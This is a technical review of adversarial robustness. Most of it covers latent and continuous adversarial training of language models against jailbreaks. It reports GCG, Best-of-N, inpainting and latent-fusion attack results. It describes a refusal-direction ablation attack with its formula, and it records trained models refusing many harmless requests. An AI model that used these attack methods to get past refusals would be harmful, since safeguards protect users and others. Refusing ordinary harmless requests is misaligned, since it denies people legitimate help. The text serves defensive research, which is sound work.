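For some data, no classifier can be both perfectly accurate and resistant to attack. Suppose each input consists of two measurements, and the correct label is +1 or −1. The first measurement is always 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The second is 0.1 when the label is +1 and −0.1 when it is −1. A classifier that relies on the second measurement is always right, but an attacker who can move an input by 0.2 can turn any input into a genuine example of the other class. This attacker can't change any answers from a classifier that relies on the first measurement, but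 that classifier is only 90% accurate.

MNIST is not like this for small perturbations, since Huster and colleagues showed that a function with low gain can classify 95% of its images robustly. But learning such a function from limited examples may still be hard. Wu and Li's theory gives some support for this, because their upper limit on the gap between training and test performance is larger for the robust loss than for the ordinary one. They note that this agrees with earlier evidence that robust learning needs more data. The limit is too loose to estimate how much more, since it is above 100 for their network, while guessing gives a loss of 2.3.

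Progress in training methods suggests that much of the accuracy lost so far was avoidable. LipNeXt improved both accuracy and certified robustness at the same distance, so earlier networks had not reached the best possible trade-off. When a network fails to fit its own training images, the cause is also more likely to be a restrictive design or poor optimisation than a conflict in the data. Newhouse and colleagues compared two training algorithms across 1,600 image classifiers and 800 small transformers, and found that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound.

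Developers still face a trade-off within a fixed design. For example, when Wu, Chen and colleagues increased the penalty on unstable predictions for their widest CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose but accuracy on unaltered images fell.

Language models must respond strongly to some small edits. For example, replacing "France" with "Spain" in a question about capitals should change the answer. But even the bound of 10 in Newhouse and colleagues' experiment allows the margin to move by thousands of times the size of the perturbation, which is more than enough for such responses. The drop in accuracy to 21.2% therefore probably comes from restricting every layer separately, not from the task requiring higher gain.

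## What it costs to train language models against perturbed activations

A cap on every layer's gain treats all directions alike. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is narrower: it trains a language model to refuse harmful requests even while an attack disturbs its activations. Each round has two steps:

1. Take a harmful request and search for the change to the activations, within a size limit, that most favours a harmful answer over a refusal.
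2. Keep this change in place and adjust the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports one configuration for this training. It adds perturbations with a length below 6.0 to the residual stream at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The search for these perturbations takes 16 gradient steps, followed by four weight updates.

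Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes only the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) limited only the number of search steps, not the size of these changes. Most versions of both methods add a loss term that preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests.

Either method takes far less computation than searching for real suffixes during training. *MixAT* (2025) estimates about $8 for LAT on a model with 7 billion parameters and $192 for a method that trains on GCG suffixes.

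Let m be the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer, and let g be its gradient with respect to the activations. For changes of length up to a small ε,

worst refusal margin ≈ m − ε|g|

Suppose the margin m is 2, the gain |g| is 4 and ε is 1, so the worst margin is −2 and the attack succeeds. Training can fix this by lowering the gain to 1, which raises the worst margin to 1, or by keeping the gain at 4 and raising the margin to 7, which raises the worst margin to 3. A Jacobian penalty reduces the response in every direction, whereas LAT does not directly reduce it in directions that do not affect refusal. A model that resists attack after LAT may therefore be as sensitive as before.

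### Training with random noise

Gu and colleagues skip the search. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds random noise at the layers where their earlier attacks succeeded and trains the model to give the same answer it gave without noise. After 20 training steps, they blend the new weights with the old ones, giving the new weights the largest share, up to 50%, that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, within 5 points of the original. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result before and after training.

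| Model | Share of new weights | Attack success at the most vulnerable layer | GSM8K (word problems) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 20% | 33% / 20% | 39% / 34% | 36% / 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety-trained | 50% | 60% / 28% | 76% / 75% | 72% / 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 30% | 44% / 25% | 65% / 62% | 78% / 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, safety-trained | 50% | 36% / 13% | 91% / 87% | 84% / 84% |
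| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 20% | 40% / 20% | 41% / 50% | 68% / 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 10% | 35% / 30% | 82% / 79% | 78% / 78% |

The losses on CommonsenseQA are small because the procedure rules out larger ones. The amount of training that Gu and colleagues had to discard is a better sign of the tradeoff. Attack success fell most, by 32 and 23 points, in the two models that kept half of the new weights, and by only 5 points in the model that kept a tenth. The most vulnerable layer changed in all six models, but the figures after training are for the new layer, so the weakness did not simply move elsewhere.

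The training also made models refuse more harmful requests when nothing disturbed their activations. On one set of such requests, compliance fell from 63% to 16% in the safety-trained Qwen model, but only from 37% to 33% in the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B. These rates call for some caution because the same Llama model complied with 45% of 420 requests from another set, AdvBench, before the training, although it had very rarely complied with that set's first 100 requests in the attack experiments. Gu and colleagues did not test the trained models on suffixes or on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

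### Attack success and benchmark scores

Several papers have tested LAT and CAT on Llama 3 8B, so their results can be compared on one base model. The next table combines results from *MixAT*, Hu and colleagues, and *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026). XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a running program.

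| Source | Training | GCG success | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MixAT* | None | 47.5% | 60.8% | – | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 7.5% | 58.0% | – | 48.4% |
| | LAT, published model | 0% | 58.3% | – | 63.6% |
| | LAT, retrained | 17.5% | 55.9% | – | 84.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | None | 39% | 63.8% | – | 66.0% |
| | CAT | 4% | 63.7% | – | 46.4% |
| | LAT | 9% | 61.9% | – | 44.4% |
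| Le and colleagues | None | 27% | 63.0% | 75.4% | – |
| | CAT | 1% | 60.5% | 67.7% | – |
| | LAT | 0% | 61.3% | 45.8% | – |

The XSTest figures can be compared only within a paper, since the untrained model answers 98% of requests in one paper and 66% in the other. *MixAT* used only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

GCG success fell sharply in every case, while MMLU fell by at most 5 points. The MMLU scores understate the damage, because LAT also lowered the GSM8K score by almost 30 points, and in most cases the trained models answered far fewer harmless requests.

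How much usefulness a model loses depends heavily on how developers train it. *MixAT* applied two versions of LAT to Zephyr-7B, a chat model with little safety training. With one, the model's MMLU score stayed near its original level and it still answered 93% of XSTest requests, but GCG attacks succeeded 45% of the time. The other cut GCG success to 20%, but MMLU fell to 23%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Developers can also adjust the strength after training with *MixAT*'s own method or CAT, because both usually store what the model learned in an adapter. In *MixAT*'s tests of these two methods, enlarging the adapter's weights lowered attack success, but scaling them beyond their trained size made the models refuse too much.

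### What multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice test shows whether a model can pick the right option, but little about how willing it is to answer open requests or how well it writes. Le and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B are the clearest example. After LAT, none of six attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time, and MMLU fell only from 46.4% to 43.8%. But the model became much less useful. It answered 13% of harmless requests, down from 78%, and its score for written conversation fell from 6.3 to 1.9 out of 10.

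Answers can get worse even when the model does not refuse. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, had a language model compare each model's written answers with those of an older model. Continuous adversarial training reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on Mistral-7B from 75% to 7%, but the share of comparisons that Mistral won fell from 91% to 16%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell less, from 91% to 77%, but GCG still succeeded 21% of the time.

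In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals with OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. LAT raised the refusal rate from 10% to 38% on Llama 3 8B, from 6% to 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 1% to 5% on Mistral-7B. Their training data included other harmless requests from OR-Bench, so the increase could be larger on unfamiliar requests. Le and colleagues found that a LAT-trained Llama 3 refused 99.6% of a harder OR-Bench subset, but they did not report the untrained model's rate.

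### From activations to suffixes

The fall in GCG success shows that training against activation changes also protects against suffixes, even though the training includes none. The same is true when a language model is used as a classifier. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. LAT cut GCG success from 97% to 2%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 98% to 95%.

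Gradient masking does not seem to explain most of the improvement. BEAST searches for suffixes without gradients, yet CAT reduced its success rate on Mistral-7B from 66% to 5% in Fu and Wang's tests. On Llama 2 7B, however, the success rate of GCG, which uses gradients, fell from 41% to 24% while BEAST's barely changed, from 18% to 17%, so masking could account for some of the apparent improvement on that model.

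Chen and colleagues found that disturbing Qwen2.5-7B's activations during training adds protection beyond what extra practice at refusing provides. They trained one version on the same data without the disturbance, and it learned the training answers fastest but remained much more vulnerable to attack.

The protection is much weaker against harmful requests in new wording. Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer, an attack they call inpainting. They then trained Llama 3 8B on such prompts, on activation changes, or on both. The table gives attack success rates, including those for Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of a request.

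| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Activation changes (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Varied prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% |

Training on activation changes provided nearly all the protection against random alterations, and training on varied prompts provided nearly all the protection against inpainting. Training on changes near a known request therefore leaves the model exposed to requests that are not close to it. A model trained with both methods did not answer fewer XSTest requests than one trained with CAT alone, which suggests that wider protection need not increase refusals.

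There is little evidence on whether training against one activation-level attack protects against others. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) describes an attack that blends the activations of a harmful request with those of a harmless one. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on average across five models. Training against it cut this to 29%, even without one of the training's loss terms. The paper notes that nobody has evaluated whether this protection extends to GCG or to other activation-level attacks.

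### A direction taken from the trained model

An attacker with access to a trained model can also build an attack from its own activations. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this in April 2025 with three versions of Llama 2 7B. One was the ordinary chat model, one had further training against changes to its embeddings, and one had LAT at layer 4. For each version, they computed the refusal direction r at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from every activation x:

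x′ = x − (r · x) r

They then sent each version 520 harmful requests. With each version's own refusal direction removed, the embedding-trained version refused 38.1% of the requests, the ordinary model 20.4% and the LAT version 16.9%. The LAT version complied with only 18 more requests than the ordinary model, and the confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't clearly support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack. It is safer to conclude that embedding training helped and LAT did not.

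The version trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) resisted refusal directions taken from the other versions better than it resisted its own. Its own direction was also the most effective against all three versions. An evaluation that reused an old refusal direction would therefore have overstated how safe LAT had made the model.

The researchers split the differences between harmful and harmless activations into components to see how LAT had changed refusal. The first two components explained about 74% of the variation in the LAT version, compared with 54% in the ordinary model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. They argue that this more compact representation gives an attacker a more accurate direction to remove. But most of the increase came from the second component, which grew from 5% to 20%. Removing a single direction should not eliminate two components unless it happens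 to capture both. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to attack, so LAT did not move refusal to a different depth.

### Lower gain or larger margins

No published study appears to have measured a language model's gain before and after this kind of training. The clearest argument that gain should fall comes from Fu and Wang's theory, which describes a simplified transformer without softmax. Its prompt contains examples of inputs and their correct outputs, and it has to predict the output for a new input. For one-dimensional inputs with a variance of 1 and a large number of examples, their solution reduces to

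prediction ≈ correct output × w² / (w² + ε²)

Here w is the embedding weight and ε is the size of the changes during training. With w = 1, the prediction is 80% of the correct output if ε is 0.5, and 50% if ε is 1. Training against larger changes makes the model respond less to everything in its prompt, including the information it needs. In this simplified model, robustness does come from lower gain, which directly reduces accuracy.

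A larger w cancels the effect. In higher dimensions, the singular values of the embedding matrix play a similar role, so Fu and Wang changed CAT to penalize variance in these values. With the penalty, Vicuna-7B won 65% of comparisons instead of 37%, though attacks on it succeeded slightly more often. Llama-3.1-8B won 30% instead of 46%. But Fu and Wang also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could preserve answer quality by itself. Varying the penalty's strength made no consistent difference, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that these singular values matter in real models.

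Chen and colleagues' own training method targets gain more directly, in effect by searching for directions with high hidden gain. It adds vectors of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts them to produce large shifts at a deeper layer, rather than a specified harmful answer. The shifts must also be consistent across harmful requests and different for each vector. The adjusted vectors often made the model comply, while random ones rarely did. Training against the adjusted vectors protected Llama 3 8B from GCG better than ordinary LAT did, and the model refused 20% of harmless OR-Bench requests instead of 38%. These results are some of the better evidence that directions with high gain are worth defending, though the variety of the vectors also contributed. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the same vectors produce smaller shifts after training.

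The closest measurement comes from speech recognition. *TransferBreaker* (2026) found that, among attacks on adversarially trained models, those causing more transcription errors also tended to move the internal representation further. The paper infers that adversarial training alone may not limit this movement enough, and adds a penalty on it. But a correlation among attacks on trained models does not show whether training lowered the models' gain.

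The increase in refusals after training is further evidence that margins change. Without a perturbation, whether a model refuses depends on the sign of its refusal margin, not on its gain. If training had lowered only the gain, the model would still answer the same harmless requests as before. The margin must therefore have moved towards refusal for many requests, including harmless ones.

Plots of internal activations are harder to interpret. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) reports that training moved attack prompts further from harmless ones in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which would be consistent with a larger margin. But Abbas and colleagues saw harmful and harmless requests become less separable in Llama 2. Both findings rely on two-dimensional projections, where distances can grow just because the activation vectors get longer. A direct test would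 compute m and |g| for the same requests before and after training, which takes only one forward and one backward pass per request.
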